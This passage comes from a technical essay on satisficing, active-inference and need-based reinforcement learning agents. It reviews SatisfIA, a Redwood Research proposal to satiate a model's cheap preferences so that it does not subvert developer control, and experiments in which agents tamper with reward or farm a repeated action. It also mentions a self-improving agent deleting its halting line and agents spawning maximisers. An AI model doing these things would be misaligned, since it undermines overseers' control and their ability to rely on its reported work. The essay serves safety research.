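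One commenter accepts this for a machine that can't improve itself and doesn't know its code contains the halting line, but is less sure about a machine that does know, because it might look for a way around the line. A self-improving agent that still tries to maximize its chance of success would have a reason to delete the line. Making p part of what the agent values causes a different problem, because the agent's goal then depends on its own beliefs, and it could meet that goal by becoming overconfident.

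### Satisficers that become maximisers

In the same discussion, Stuart Armstrong refers to his argument that satisficers want to become maximisers, and comments that reaching a goal with a set probability doesn't seem to be a stable aim for an AI that can change itself. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Becoming a maximiser with the same goal, or building one, will usually be good enough because a maximiser is very likely to succeed. It may also be easier than finding a moderate plan. Another commenter adds that an agent has a positive reason to become an optimiser whenever its chance of success is below its threshold.

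The divergence-minimising agent has some protection against creating a maximiser, because its risk rises when success becomes more likely than C specifies. If C gives success a probability of 0.99 and the agent already succeeds with that probability, creating a maximiser that succeeds with probability 0.9999 would raise its risk by 0.0095 nats. But if the agent's own best plan succeeds with probability 0.9, that plan has a risk of 0.144 nats. The maximiser's risk is much lower than that, so the agent will create it unless it can find an intermediate plan with even lower risk.

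Penalizing effort doesn't necessarily prevent this either. An agent that avoids effort might start a copy of itself that doesn't, and let the copy do the work. A commenter on the puzzle suggests penalizing the agent for the resources that it and its helpers use. That would work if the agent could predict its helpers' use and the designer could define what counts as a helper.

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig on non-maximising AI designs, tries to remove the loophole by having the agent aim at a target exactly. According to the project, maximising would still satisfy an agent that wants at least a certain amount, but not one that wants the expected amount to equal the target.

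Before it acts, a SatisfIA agent works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each situation and after each action. It then picks two actions, one that would leave it at or below its target on average and one that would leave it at or above. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal its target. After it sees the result, it rescales its target to the range that is still achievable. The project proves that the agent meets its target in expectation if the target was achievable at the start and the agent's model is correct.

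An agent can meet its goal exactly on average and still miss it by a lot in individual runs. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and aims for one in total. It tosses a coin each day and ends up with one apple only half the time. In another, an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore adds criteria that favour moderate actions, but simple ones don't always work. In one test, an agent needed 14 apples by the end of a week and could harvest or eat up to six a day. Under one criterion, it harvested the maximum on the first two days. Under another, it procrastinated for four days and then had to take extreme actions.

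The SatisfIA project compares its approach with active inference. It bans maximising but allows minimising free energy, which it regards as a function of how the agent chooses and not of the state of the world. In the paperclip example, both kinds of agent stop when the target probability of success is 0.99. When the target is 0.995, the divergence-minimising agent still stops, but the SatisfIA agent recounts with probability 0.51 so that its overall chance of success is exactly 0.995.

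Exact targets don't fully answer Armstrong's objection. Suppose a SatisfIA agent has a target success probability of 0.99 and can either follow its own plan, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or create a maximiser, which succeeds with probability 0.9999. To hit the target exactly, it would create the maximiser about 90 percent of the time. SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent might "outsource" maximisation to others and says that a rule against this is beyond the project's current scope.

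### Giving AI models what they cheaply want

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the idea of satisfaction to AI models. Training may give a model preferences that its developers didn't intend, and some of these may take little to satisfy. The post's main example is a desire for high scores. Developers could satisfy a model that wants only the score by computing a training update with the maximum reward, without deploying the updated model. The model would receive the maximum reward after each task unless the developers caught it undermining their control. It could also earn a small bonus for good work.

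To find a suitable payment, developers would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a lottery. The lottery has a 0.99 probability (the satiation level) of giving the model the cheap outcome it most prefers, and otherwise gives a neutral outcome, such as an average reward. Developers would adjust the payment until the model is indifferent between the two. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the model and the cheap outcome is worth 1, the payment is then worth 0.99.

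The model may doubt that the developers will keep their promise. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 that they will, cooperation has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Subversion that succeeds with probability p has an expected value of p, because success brings the favourite outcome, worth 1, and failure brings the neutral one, worth 0. The model therefore prefers subversion only if it thinks the probability of success is above about 0.89.

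Trust matters as much as the payment in this formula, and it may be harder to establish. With trust at 0.5, the threshold is only 0.495, and no satiation level can raise it above 0.5. The post acknowledges that models have good reason for doubt, because their developers can manipulate what they believe.

In this calculation, a satiated model could still gain a little more, like the reward-maximising agent with its paperclips, but it holds back because pursuing that gain would risk nearly everything. An active-inference agent with C at 0.99 would have no such gain to pursue. The proposal only has to make cooperation the better bet, so it doesn't need to eliminate the gain.

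The post compares unintended preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can drive people to steal if they have no honest way to eat. In its other example, a hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls the food and can see what it is doing, but is less helpful when it is out of sight or near spilled food. Safety research resembles the second situation because developers often can't check the work, so the post favors a model that isn't hungry.

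The main danger is an ambition that the payments can't satisfy. In the author's example, a model's motivation is 90 percent easily satisfied preferences and 10 percent ambitious, harmful ones. If the model fully trusts the developers, a payment of 0.99 leaves only 0.009 of the easily satisfied part unsatisfied, compared with 0.1 of the ambitious part. Ambition then makes up 92 percent of what the model could still gain. The author says that satiation makes such a model essentially wholly ambitious, except that it remains unusually afraid of being caught. Because of this fear, the threshold for subversion falls only from 0.89 to 0.80 when trust is back at 0.9 and successful subversion would satisfy both parts.

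The post states that satiation won't work indefinitely. A model far more powerful than humanity could be confident of exceeding any threshold, and a weaker one might overestimate its chances. Developers might also become complacent if they assumed payments could explain away every sign of misbehaviour. According to the post, satiation could still help with models that mostly want to be useful, can't yet overpower their developers, and cut corners to score well.

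Finding out what a model wants is currently the biggest obstacle. The procedure was tried in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. In one, the model reluctantly chose a charitable donation. In the other, it declined both options and denied having preferences of this kind. The first conversation also contained a mistake that made the guaranteed option at least as good as the lottery. The two conversations provide little evidence about what such models want, and none about whether payment would change their behaviour.

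Reviewers of the post disagreed most about whether a satiated model would stop trying. A model that kept debugging because it wanted reward might give up sooner once the reward was guaranteed. The author suggests that this would be mildly reassuring, since a model that doesn't pursue reward relentlessly is less likely to seize power to get it. Developers could train the model to work hard even when its reward is guaranteed, but this might make it want more than they can easily give.

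## Active-inference agents that learn their models and preferences

The agents in the earlier calculations knew what their actions would do, apart from details such as a coin's bias. A designer can't write down that knowledge for an agent that sees through a camera, because there are too many possible images. Deep active inference trains neural networks to learn it. An encoder turns an image into a belief about the hidden state, a transition network predicts the next hidden state for each action, and a decoder turns a hidden state back into a predicted image. Some designs add a critic, a network that estimates each action's expected free energy, G, so the agent doesn't have to evaluate every sequence of actions.

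Such an agent minimises an estimate of G, and a mistake in the estimate can make it look satisfied. Suppose the charging robot has to learn what re-docking does. Its preferences still give the dock a probability of 0.9, and re-docking still succeeds nine times in ten, but after an unlucky start its network predicts success only one time in ten. The estimated risk of re-docking is then 1.758 nats instead of zero. The estimated risk of staying put is 0.105 nats, so a robot that always takes the lowest-scoring action stays on the dock and never gathers the data that would correct the mistake.

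The opposite mistake, overestimating an action, tends to correct itself, so the mistakes that last are those that make an untried action look worse than it is. If the network predicts success with probability 0.9 but worn contacts have cut the real chance to 0.5, the estimated risk is zero and the real risk is 0.511 nats. The robot keeps re-docking, lands on the floor half the time and learns from the failures.

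*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) defines expected free energy to include novelty, a reward for learning about the model itself, which should prevent this. The robot would try re-docking again if it expected to learn more than about 1.65 nats from the attempt. But a deep agent has to estimate novelty too.

Preferences also affect what an agent learns, even when they play no part in its learning rule, as in Grimbly and colleagues' foraging simulations. Torresan and colleagues found something similar in maze agents that learned the effects of their moves using tables instead of networks. Agents with hard goals and intermediate targets stuck to one of the six successful routes and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without intermediate targets made more mistakes but eventually found all six, so they might cope better if something blocked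 a route. However, their estimates could mislead them by giving a very low expected free energy to some sequences of moves that missed the goal. The share of these agents that succeeded dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering.

### An agent that settled on one action

In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built a deep agent one network at a time and tested each version on the dSprites task. The agent sees a square, an ellipse or a heart and can move it up, down, left or right. Squares belong in the bottom left corner and the other shapes in the bottom right. When a shape crosses the bottom line, the agent receives a reward that is positive towards the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative towards the wrong corner. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 moves, the agent receives −1.

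Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. The first two versions modelled the images but moved at random and ended with a total reward of about −7,000. A deep Q-network, a standard reward-maximising learner, collected about 50,000.

The next version had a critic, which Champion and colleagues trained with five different scores. All five subtract reward, and four also include a term meant to represent information. The table shows the results when the agent usually took the critic's best action and otherwise moved at random. The "perceived" state is the encoder's belief after the next image.

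| Term added to the negative reward | Actions it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the predicted state from the perceived state | Those whose results the agent predicts well | Failed |
| The same divergence with the two swapped | Those whose results the agent predicts well | Failed |
| Entropy of the predicted state minus entropy of the perceived state | Those with confident predictions and unclear results | Failed |
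| Entropy of the perceived state minus entropy of the predicted state | Those with uncertain predictions and clear results | Failed, with a numerical breakdown |
| None | Those that bring reward | Solved the task |

The reward-only agent also solved the task when it always took the action it valued most highly, but even this agent failed when it sampled actions with a softmax. Champion and colleagues suggest that the critic's values may have been so close together that the softmax chose almost at random. A more complete version, which added a network for choosing actions, did even worse. Most of its 15 variants crashed, and the one that didn't crash scored no better than random play.

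The first score in the table was their main estimate of expected free energy for an action a:

G(a) ≈ KL[ P(s′ | s, a) ‖ Q(s′) ] − ψ r

P is the transition network's prediction of the next state s′, Q is the encoder's belief about that state after the next image, r is the reward and ψ is its weight. The agent minimising this score chose "down" almost every time. Its transition network made confident predictions about the results of moving down and uncertain ones about the other three moves. The entropy of the agent's action probabilities soon fell to zero. The reward-only agent kept using left and right, which it needed to reach the corners.

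Champion and colleagues explain that an agent that keeps choosing one action becomes expert at predicting its results, which makes the divergence small. "Down" is also the best action to repeat. Shapes are on the left as often as on the right, so the rewards for moving straight down average zero. An agent that repeated any other action would run out of time and receive −1.

An example with invented numbers shows why the agent keeps this habit. Suppose each move down adds 0.1 nats of divergence, each sideways move adds 0.8 because the agent has less practice with it, and the correct corner brings a reward of 1, with ψ also 1. Lower scores are better. Going straight down in four moves scores 0.4 on average. Adding two sideways moves brings the shape to the correct corner but scores 1.0. If the agent practised sideways moves until they also added only 0.1, the route to the corner would score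 −0.4 and beat going straight down. But the agent doesn't practise them because they currently score worse.

### Why the estimate penalised learning

Standard expected free energy would have the opposite effect on the agent, because it subtracts expected information. Suppose the agent thinks a move is equally likely to leave the shape on the left or the right, and the next image will make it 99 percent sure which. Epistemic value should lower the score by about 0.64 nats. But in the estimate, the prediction of 0.5 for each side diverges from the encoder's 0.99 and 0.01 by 1.61 nats, which raises the score.

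The exact formula pairs each possible state with the images that state would produce. The estimate uses one real image and averages over all the states the agent had predicted, including those the image rules out. The result is a divergence, which can't be negative, so a term that should lower the score can only raise it. The effect resembles that of the free energy of the future, an objective under which an agent tries to learn as little as possible.

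The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about this way of estimating G than about expected free energy itself. The fourth score in the table has the usual sign, since it favours actions that turn uncertainty into clear knowledge, but its training run broke down after about 270,000 steps, so it doesn't provide a fair comparison. The signs in the printed equations are also unclear, because the agents are supposed to minimise G, but the formulas for training the critic and choosing the best action take a maximum. The reward-only agent succeeded, which suggests that the code treated reward correctly, and the fixation on "down" is consistent with a penalty for poor prediction.

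Champion and colleagues call the right formulation an open question. In two small experiments with exact tables, their definition of epistemic value encouraged or discouraged exploration, depending on how they set up the distributions.

They also tested whether the information term could spoil behaviour that an agent had already begun to learn. They trained agents to maximise reward alone for 200,000 steps, then added a fraction of the term to the score. Adding even 1 percent of it sharply reduced the reward the agents collected. The term is a divergence, which has no upper limit, so a small fraction of it can still outweigh a reward.

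An agent can settle this way before reaching its goal because its score adds together how well it predicts and how well it performs, so good predictions can hide poor performance. The mismatch that nearly vanished was between the agent's predictions and its perceptions, whereas the argument about satisfaction concerns the mismatch between predictions and preferences. The agent also kept acting, since the task has no idle action. Crossing the bottom line appears to end the trial, so the experiment can't show what the successful agent would have done after reaching a corner.

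### Preferences learned from experience

In all of these agents, the designer set the preference distribution C, and the agent had to make its predictions match C. Risk also falls if the preferences move towards the predictions. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested this in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), using a mechanism they call Pepper.

They first trained a network to model the environment and then froze it, so that any later change in behaviour came from the preferences. The agent began with no preference among states. It acted for an episode, and afterwards added what it had encountered to a set of counts:

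dᵢ ← dᵢ + α sᵢ

Here dᵢ is the count for state category i, sᵢ records how much the agent encountered that category, and α is the learning rate. Every count starts at 1. The average preference for a category is its count divided by the sum of all counts, but when the agent plans, it draws its preferences at random around these averages. The draws vary less as the counts grow, which represents greater confidence in the preferences. A second version of Pepper counts reward categories instead of states.

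For example, suppose an agent can visit four places and learns with α = 1. In every 50-step episode, it spends 60 percent of its time at the first place, 20 percent at each of the next two and none at the fourth. After one episode, its average preferences for the four places are 0.574, 0.204, 0.204 and 0.019. The table shows how its risk changes, calculated from its average preferences and measured in nats.

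| Episodes completed | Risk of carrying on as before | Risk of going to the fourth place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.436 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 3.989 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 4.644 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 7.826 |

The agent behaves the same way throughout. Its risk has almost disappeared because its preferences have come to match its habits, so being satisfied means only that things are going as usual. The fourth place has become very unattractive to it, although nothing bad ever happened there.

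Chance can determine which habits an agent acquires. Suppose two places are equally good. An agent with a precision of 1 looks one step ahead and updates its counts after every step. Like the charging robot, it visits each place with the probability that C assigns to it, but each visit now makes a return to that place more likely. The share of time it spends at each place eventually settles, and is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. This process is called Pólya's urn. An agent that always takes the lowest-scoring action instead stays at whichever place it visited first, unless curiosity draws it away.

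### Habits in stable and changing worlds

Sajid and colleagues tested Pepper in two environments. One, FrozenLake, is a 16-by-16 grid in which each tile is frozen, a hole, a goal or a sub-goal. They removed the usual reward for reaching the goal and penalty for falling in a hole. Each of ten agents ran for 50 episodes of 50 steps. The map either stayed the same or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps, which they call 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent volatility.

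The researchers measured exploration by the Hausdorff distance between an agent's paths in different episodes. This is the largest distance from any position on one path to the nearest position on the other. Identical paths have a distance of zero, and if one path takes a detour that strays up to five tiles from the other, the distance is five. The researchers interpreted a high distance as exploration and a low one as preference satisfaction. They also measured the entropy of the preferences, which is low when the agent strongly prefers a few states.

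In the unchanging world, agents that learned preferences over states stayed in a small patch of the lake, and their preferences became steadily more precise. When the map changed every 20 steps, the agents explored most and took long paths from their starting points. When it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying preferences. They learned to prefer two locations and, whatever the map looked like, headed straight for one of them, depending on where they started. Sajid and colleagues compare this to ignoring a noisy television. An agent that used standard expected free energy and had no learned preferences also explored more as the world became volatile, because there was more uncertainty to resolve.

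The low distance in the unchanging world is hard to interpret because agents there began every episode at the same position, while agents in the changing worlds began at different ones. An agent that never moved would score zero in the unchanging world but would appear to explore in the changing ones. Starting positions don't explain why agents explored less at 100 percent volatility than at 50 percent, since they varied in both. A low distance also doesn't show whether an agent repeats a path because it prefers it or because it is stuck.

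Preferences over reward categories hardly differed between stable and changing worlds. Agents that learn to prefer what they often encounter will tend to prefer whatever is common. Neutral tiles covered most of the map, so the agents mostly learned to prefer those, although some came to prefer sub-goals.

The second environment, TileWorld, is a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles. Three agents explored it in 200-step episodes while the floor switched between its original pattern and a random one every ten steps. With either kind of learned preference, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls. When an agent started an episode right beside a wall, it stayed there.

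This behaviour is close to stopping once satisfied, and it happened even though the floor kept changing. Sajid and colleagues attribute it to quickly learned preferences for the walls, a small number of possible states and a model that predicted the future well. However, three agents is a small sample, and nobody had set the walls as a goal.

In a further FrozenLake experiment, Sajid and colleagues deleted the agents' old preferences after five episodes. The agents then replaced one favourite state with another, even in an unchanging world, and their preferences stayed less certain. Similarly, the coin-tossing agent's curiosity returned when it gave old tosses less weight, although in that case the agent lost knowledge rather than preferences.

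Sajid and colleagues note that removing reward, as Pepper does, also removes the only clear way to specify the agent's task, and they advise against using Pepper for autonomous vehicles. They also mention kleptomania as an example of a learned preference that conflicts with a person's objective goals. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* describes another approach, where an agent learns its preferences from an expert. A bad outcome could still satisfy those preferences, but it would at least resemble what the expert sought.

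### Recent agents after success

Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, trained an agent for a job that never ends. The agent switches identical machines in a simulated car factory on and off to save energy without losing much production. One network chooses the actions, and another predicts the result of following the first network's choices for 300 steps, so the agent doesn't have to search through action sequences.

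Over a simulated month, the best of the trained agents used 12.5 percent less energy than leaving every machine on, and production fell by 2.6 percent. A deep Q-network saved 9.9 percent of the energy and lost 3.3 percent of production. During training, the agent's expected free energy and performance levelled off while its model of the factory kept improving. The training procedure updates the model on a fixed schedule whatever the agent's score, so this improvement isn't evidence that the agent stays curious once its preferences are satisfied.

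The agent's preferences concern production and energy use over the previous eight hours, which can span thousands of actions. Older hours drop out of the calculation, so the agent has to keep performing well to keep its score high, much as the temperature agent had to keep heating. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues report totals for the month, from which we can't tell whether the agent switched machines less often when its score was high.

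Other recent work focuses on learning speed or the computation needed for planning, which can both be studied without observing what an agent does after it reaches its preferred outcome. *AXIOM* (2025) introduces a benchmark for how efficiently an agent learns to play simple video games within 10,000 interactions. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) addresses the difficulty of calculating expected free energy for every possible sequence of a robot's actions.

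In these experiments, the TileWorld agents beside their walls come closest to trained agents at rest in their preferred state. A better test would give an agent a goal, let it continue after success with an idle action available, and record both its real outcomes and its estimated scores. From the scores alone, it could be hard to tell an agent at rest at its goal from one that had wrongly learned that every other action was worse.

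## A reinforcement learner rewarded for relieving its needs

A trained agent can fall short of its own objective, like the agent that kept moving its shapes straight down. Metoyer measured a similar shortfall in reinforcement learners over many more runs. These agents received a satiation reward, whose total can't exceed the drive at the start of an episode, and some could also relieve all their needs with one action. None of them minimise expected free energy, but those with that action show what a trained agent does when it can always satisfy its needs in one step.

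### Three needs and a reset

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid at a time. If it succeeds at step t of an episode with a limit of T steps, it receives a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, which is close to 1 for a quick success, and if it fails, it receives no task reward.

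The agent also has three needs: explore, grasp and open. Each has a level between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and rises by a fixed amount per step, the growth rate. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the explore need by 0.1. Picking up an object resets the grasp need to zero, and unlocking or opening a door does the same for the open need. The drive is the sum of the three squared levels, so it starts at 0.75. An unrelieved need reaches its maximum after 80 steps at a growth rate of 1/160, and after 20 steps at 1/40.

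All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. After the agent has acted for a while, PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected, and makes those with higher advantages slightly more likely. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each small batch of experience to a standard size, and Metoyer ran the main DoorKey comparison both with and without rescaling. Each run lasted two million steps.

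MiniGrid has a seventh action, "done", which does nothing in these tasks. In half of the main comparison, Metoyer changed it to set all three needs to zero, which gives the agent a reward equal to whatever drive it had. This is tampering, because the agent changes the need levels from which the reward is computed without doing anything the needs are meant to encourage. The reward formula stays the same.

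### Satisfied agents that kept moving

Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Growth rate | Advantages rescaled | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
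| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor runs with the reset to succeed, but none did.

The DoorKey agents with the reset picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. Their episodes averaged between 607 and 635 steps, so they usually ran out of time. They still kept their needs low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on 200 layouts, their drive averaged between 0.018 and 0.043 over an episode, compared with 0.75 at the start.

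The agents kept acting when their drive was low. The entropy of their action choices was between 1.84 and 1.94 nats, close to the 1.946 nats of choosing among seven actions at random. They used the reset on 6 to 27 percent of steps, depending on the condition, compared with 14 percent for random choice. The rest of the time they turned, moved, and picked things up and put them down, with little pattern.

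The trained agents could have rested, and they would have earned slightly more reward by doing so. An agent that chose the reset at every step would stand still with all its needs at zero. It would earn 0.75 on the first step and lose nothing afterwards, which is the highest return possible without solving the task. The trained agents earned between 0.694 and 0.722 from relief after discounting. Of the four behaviours that can be mistaken for stopping, theirs was closest to acting without direction.

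### What the reward favoured

Solving the task would have earned the agent the highest return. A failed episode can return at most the starting drive of 0.75, however often the agent resets, while a successful one can earn nearly all of that plus the task reward.

In the longest of the 200 DoorKey layouts, the shortest route takes 26 steps. An agent that resets once and then follows this route arrives at step 27. Its task reward is 1 − 0.9 × 27/640 = 0.962, or 0.741 after discounting at 0.99 per step. The reset adds 0.75, so the agent earns 1.491 in total if its needs don't grow on the way, about twice the most it could earn without completing the task.

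The figure changes only a little when needs grow. Metoyer compared routes with one reset at the start and routes that added a second just before the goal. The better route had a return of at least 1.462 on every layout and at every growth rate used to train agents with the reset. At a growth rate of 1/160, the best DoorKey route used one reset on 143 layouts and two on the other 57. At 1/40, it used two on every layout.

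So the best agent does tamper, but briefly and for very little gain. Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified grid without the explore need, resetting added 0.012 to the best possible return at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. The PPO agents lost a task worth most of a point by resetting.

A reward for falling drive is close to reward shaping. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also mention this connection in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping adds intermediate rewards that cancel out over an episode, so they help an agent learn without changing which behaviour is best. The exact shaping reward would be the drive before a step minus 0.99 times the drive after it. Metoyer's reward subtracts the whole drive after the step, so it amounts to the shaping reward plus a penalty of 1 percent of the remaining drive. When an agent's needs are near zero, that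 penalty is negligible, and nearly all the reward it can still gain comes from the task.

The agents failed because they didn't learn to pursue their goal perfectly in training, though doing so would have been fine. Bostrom's paperclip counter raises a different problem, since it pursues its goal perfectly and does something its designer would hate. A ceiling on reward removes the incentive to give up on the task, but it can't guarantee that a learner will discover how to do it.

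### Why the agents didn't learn the task

Without the reset, the satiation reward helped considerably. Agents trained with rescaling on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also had needs growing at 1/160 solved it in all 20. The improvement seems to have come from the first reward for the key and the door. Agents whose needs never grew back took a median of about 283,000 steps to first solve the task, compared with 312,000 for those whose needs did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Metoyer had predicted that returning needs would make the agents learn faster.

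The reset removes most of this guidance, so an agent that resets often gets almost no reward for making progress. The grasp need starts at 0.5 and contributes 0.25 to the drive, so picking up the key at that level gives a reward of about 0.25. Seven steps after a reset, at the slower growth rate, the need has reached only 0.044, and picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002.

But lost guidance can't be the whole explanation. If the reset had only made the satiation reward useless, the agents should have done about as well as those with the task reward alone, which solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. They solved it in only 1 of 20, so they did worse with a satiation reward they could give themselves than with none.

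Metoyer proposes that an agent acting at random already collects most of the available relief. The study didn't measure this, but a rough calculation supports it for slowly growing needs. If an agent chooses each of its seven actions with equal probability, and only the reset relieves its needs, it can expect a discounted return of about 0.69 at a growth rate of 1/160. The trained agents earned 0.694 with rescaling and 0.710 without, so two million steps of training had brought them almost no more relief than random behaviour would have.

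At a growth rate of 1/40, random choice would earn only about 0.55, because needs grow a lot in the seven steps between resets. The trained agents earned 0.722 and 0.701, so they had learned something, and they used the reset more often than chance. After the first 200,000 steps with rescaling, they were choosing it 71 percent of the time, which is close to standing still. This later fell to 27 percent, plausibly because each reset brings almost no reward when resets are frequent. A reset one step after the previous one earns about 0.002.

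PPO usually includes a small bonus for varied choices, to keep an agent from settling on one behaviour too early. When no action is much better than another, this bonus can determine how the agent behaves, and it favours acting at random over resting. Metoyer used a single setting for the bonus and says that it may matter a great deal here. An agent trained with a smaller bonus might well have stood still.

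The agents ignored the goal, which was worth much more than the remaining relief, for a separate reason. Most had come across it only by accident and never learned to return. Half of the DoorKey runs with the reset reached the goal within their first 27,344 steps, and only one of the 80 never did. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to reach it regularly before their success declined.

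Metoyer suggests that with rescaling, the frequent small rewards for relief set the scale for the reward PPO receives from an occasional success. The data can't confirm this. Without rescaling, runs with relief rewards also failed, but so did all 20 runs with only the task reward, so these failures don't show what the reset contributed.

Metoyer compares the reset with an experiment by Burda and colleagues, in which a curious agent could change the channel on a television showing random images. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents still found the task reward. The reward for curiosity had no limit, so an agent could keep collecting it from the television indefinitely. The reset distracted agents more thoroughly, even though the total reward from it could never exceed 0.75.

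### A price on the reset

Metoyer also trained agents that lost a fixed amount of reward each time they used the reset. The last column gives the total discounted reward that an agent acting at random loses this way.

| Price per reset | Runs that solved DoorKey | Median share of steps spent resetting | Charge for random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.14 |
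| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 1.43 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 14.3 |

With a penalty of 0.01, an agent can continue to behave almost at random and still keep most of its reward from relief. At 0.1, the penalties for random behaviour add up to about twice the maximum reward available from relief. The agent then has a strong reason to stop resetting. Once it stops, its needs build up, and the key and the door become rewarding again.

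In the simplified grid, a perfect optimiser stops resetting at a penalty of 0.0114, between the penalty that failed and the one that worked. Metoyer didn't test penalties in between, so it isn't clear how closely the trained agents follow that threshold. At 0.1, 7 of the 20 agents still reset at least once per episode but solved the task. They learned more slowly than agents that never had the reset, but Metoyer had expected only 3 of the 20 to solve it.

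This penalty works somewhat like the preferences against effort in the earlier calculations. The charging robot needed a penalty to choose resting over an equally good action, whereas these agents needed one to give up an action that kept them satisfied. They used the time to work.

### Picking up the same key again

Some agents without the reset found another way to relieve a need repeatedly. They picked up the key, dropped it and picked it up again until the episode ended. Metoyer calls this farming. It differs from tampering because the agent does perform the rewarded action, but to no purpose.

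Farming was more common when the needs grew faster. With rescaling, no DoorKey run farmed at growth rates of 1/640 or 1/160, but 4 of 20 farmed at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. All nine runs that failed without the reset at a growth rate of 1/40 farmed.

Farming didn't maximize reward either. Each regrab is rewarded only for relieving the need that has grown since the last one. Meanwhile, the explore and open needs rise almost to their maximum of 1, so the drive ends near 2 or above, and the agent's total for the episode is around 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the farmers' totals ranged from −1.54 to −1.27. On each of the 200 layouts, the best route to the goal returned more than any of these agents did. With needs growing that fast, the best route usually included one extra drop and regrab on the way to the goal, so a little farming can increase the total.

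These agents are more like an animal that compulsively satisfies one need while its others go unmet. They weren't satisfied overall, but their high drive didn't push them towards the door that would have lowered it.

Metoyer proposed that an agent starts farming before it first finds the goal and then can't stop. To test this, Metoyer started some agents in the room with the goal early in training. Of these, 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help, so the explanation is probably wrong. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, up to a median peak of 28 times per episode at the fastest growth rate, but nearly all of them stopped doing this, and every run solved the task. In DoorKey, turning off rescaling also prevented farming.

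In one condition, Metoyer replaced the needs with a reward that has no ceiling, a fixed bonus for each event that the agent received every time it repeated the event. The agent farmed this bonus in all 20 runs, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points of bonus per episode. Solving the task brings at most 1 point, so farming was a sensible response to the reward. With the same algorithm, also without rescaling, no agent farmed the satiation reward, and all of them solved the task. Limiting the total reward therefore prevented this kind of exploitation, but it failed when a single action could supply the whole permitted amount.

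### How much weight the study can bear

The difference between runs with and without the reset is far too large to be chance. It appeared in two tasks and at two growth rates, whether or not rescaling was used. The agents' limited view of the grid doesn't explain it, because agents with the same view solved the task without the reset.

How widely the result applies is much less certain. Metoyer worked alone and tested one algorithm on two small grids. Apart from rescaling, Metoyer kept nearly all of its settings the same throughout, including the bonus for varied choices that may have kept the agents from resting. The reset was also unusually convenient because it was always available, relieved every need completely and, in the main comparison, carried no penalty. The calculation that solving was the best behaviour came after the experiments, covers only sampled layouts and assumes that the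 agent sees the whole grid.

The software also had a flaw that made it miss door events during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment. The flaw affected agents with and without the reset, so it probably didn't cause the difference between them, but Metoyer can't say how correcting it would change the results.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and, for the last three rounds, recorded a digital fingerprint of the file. A reader can use the fingerprints to check that those files haven't changed since. But no outside service timestamped them, so the only evidence for when they were written is Metoyer's own record, which gives times on 26 and 27 October 2026. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 were unsupported, including the one about farming in a second task and the one about a price of 0.1. These failures count against Metoyer's understanding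 of why the agents behave as they do. They also make it more believable that the predictions came first, since someone writing them afterwards would have had little reason to include so many wrong ones.

A replication would be easy, since the runs in the last four rounds took 12.8 hours in total on one desktop computer, and the code and trained agents are public. The most useful change would be to vary the bonus for random choices, which could show whether the agents' aimlessness comes from satisfaction or from PPO.

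### A robot that could charge for pleasure

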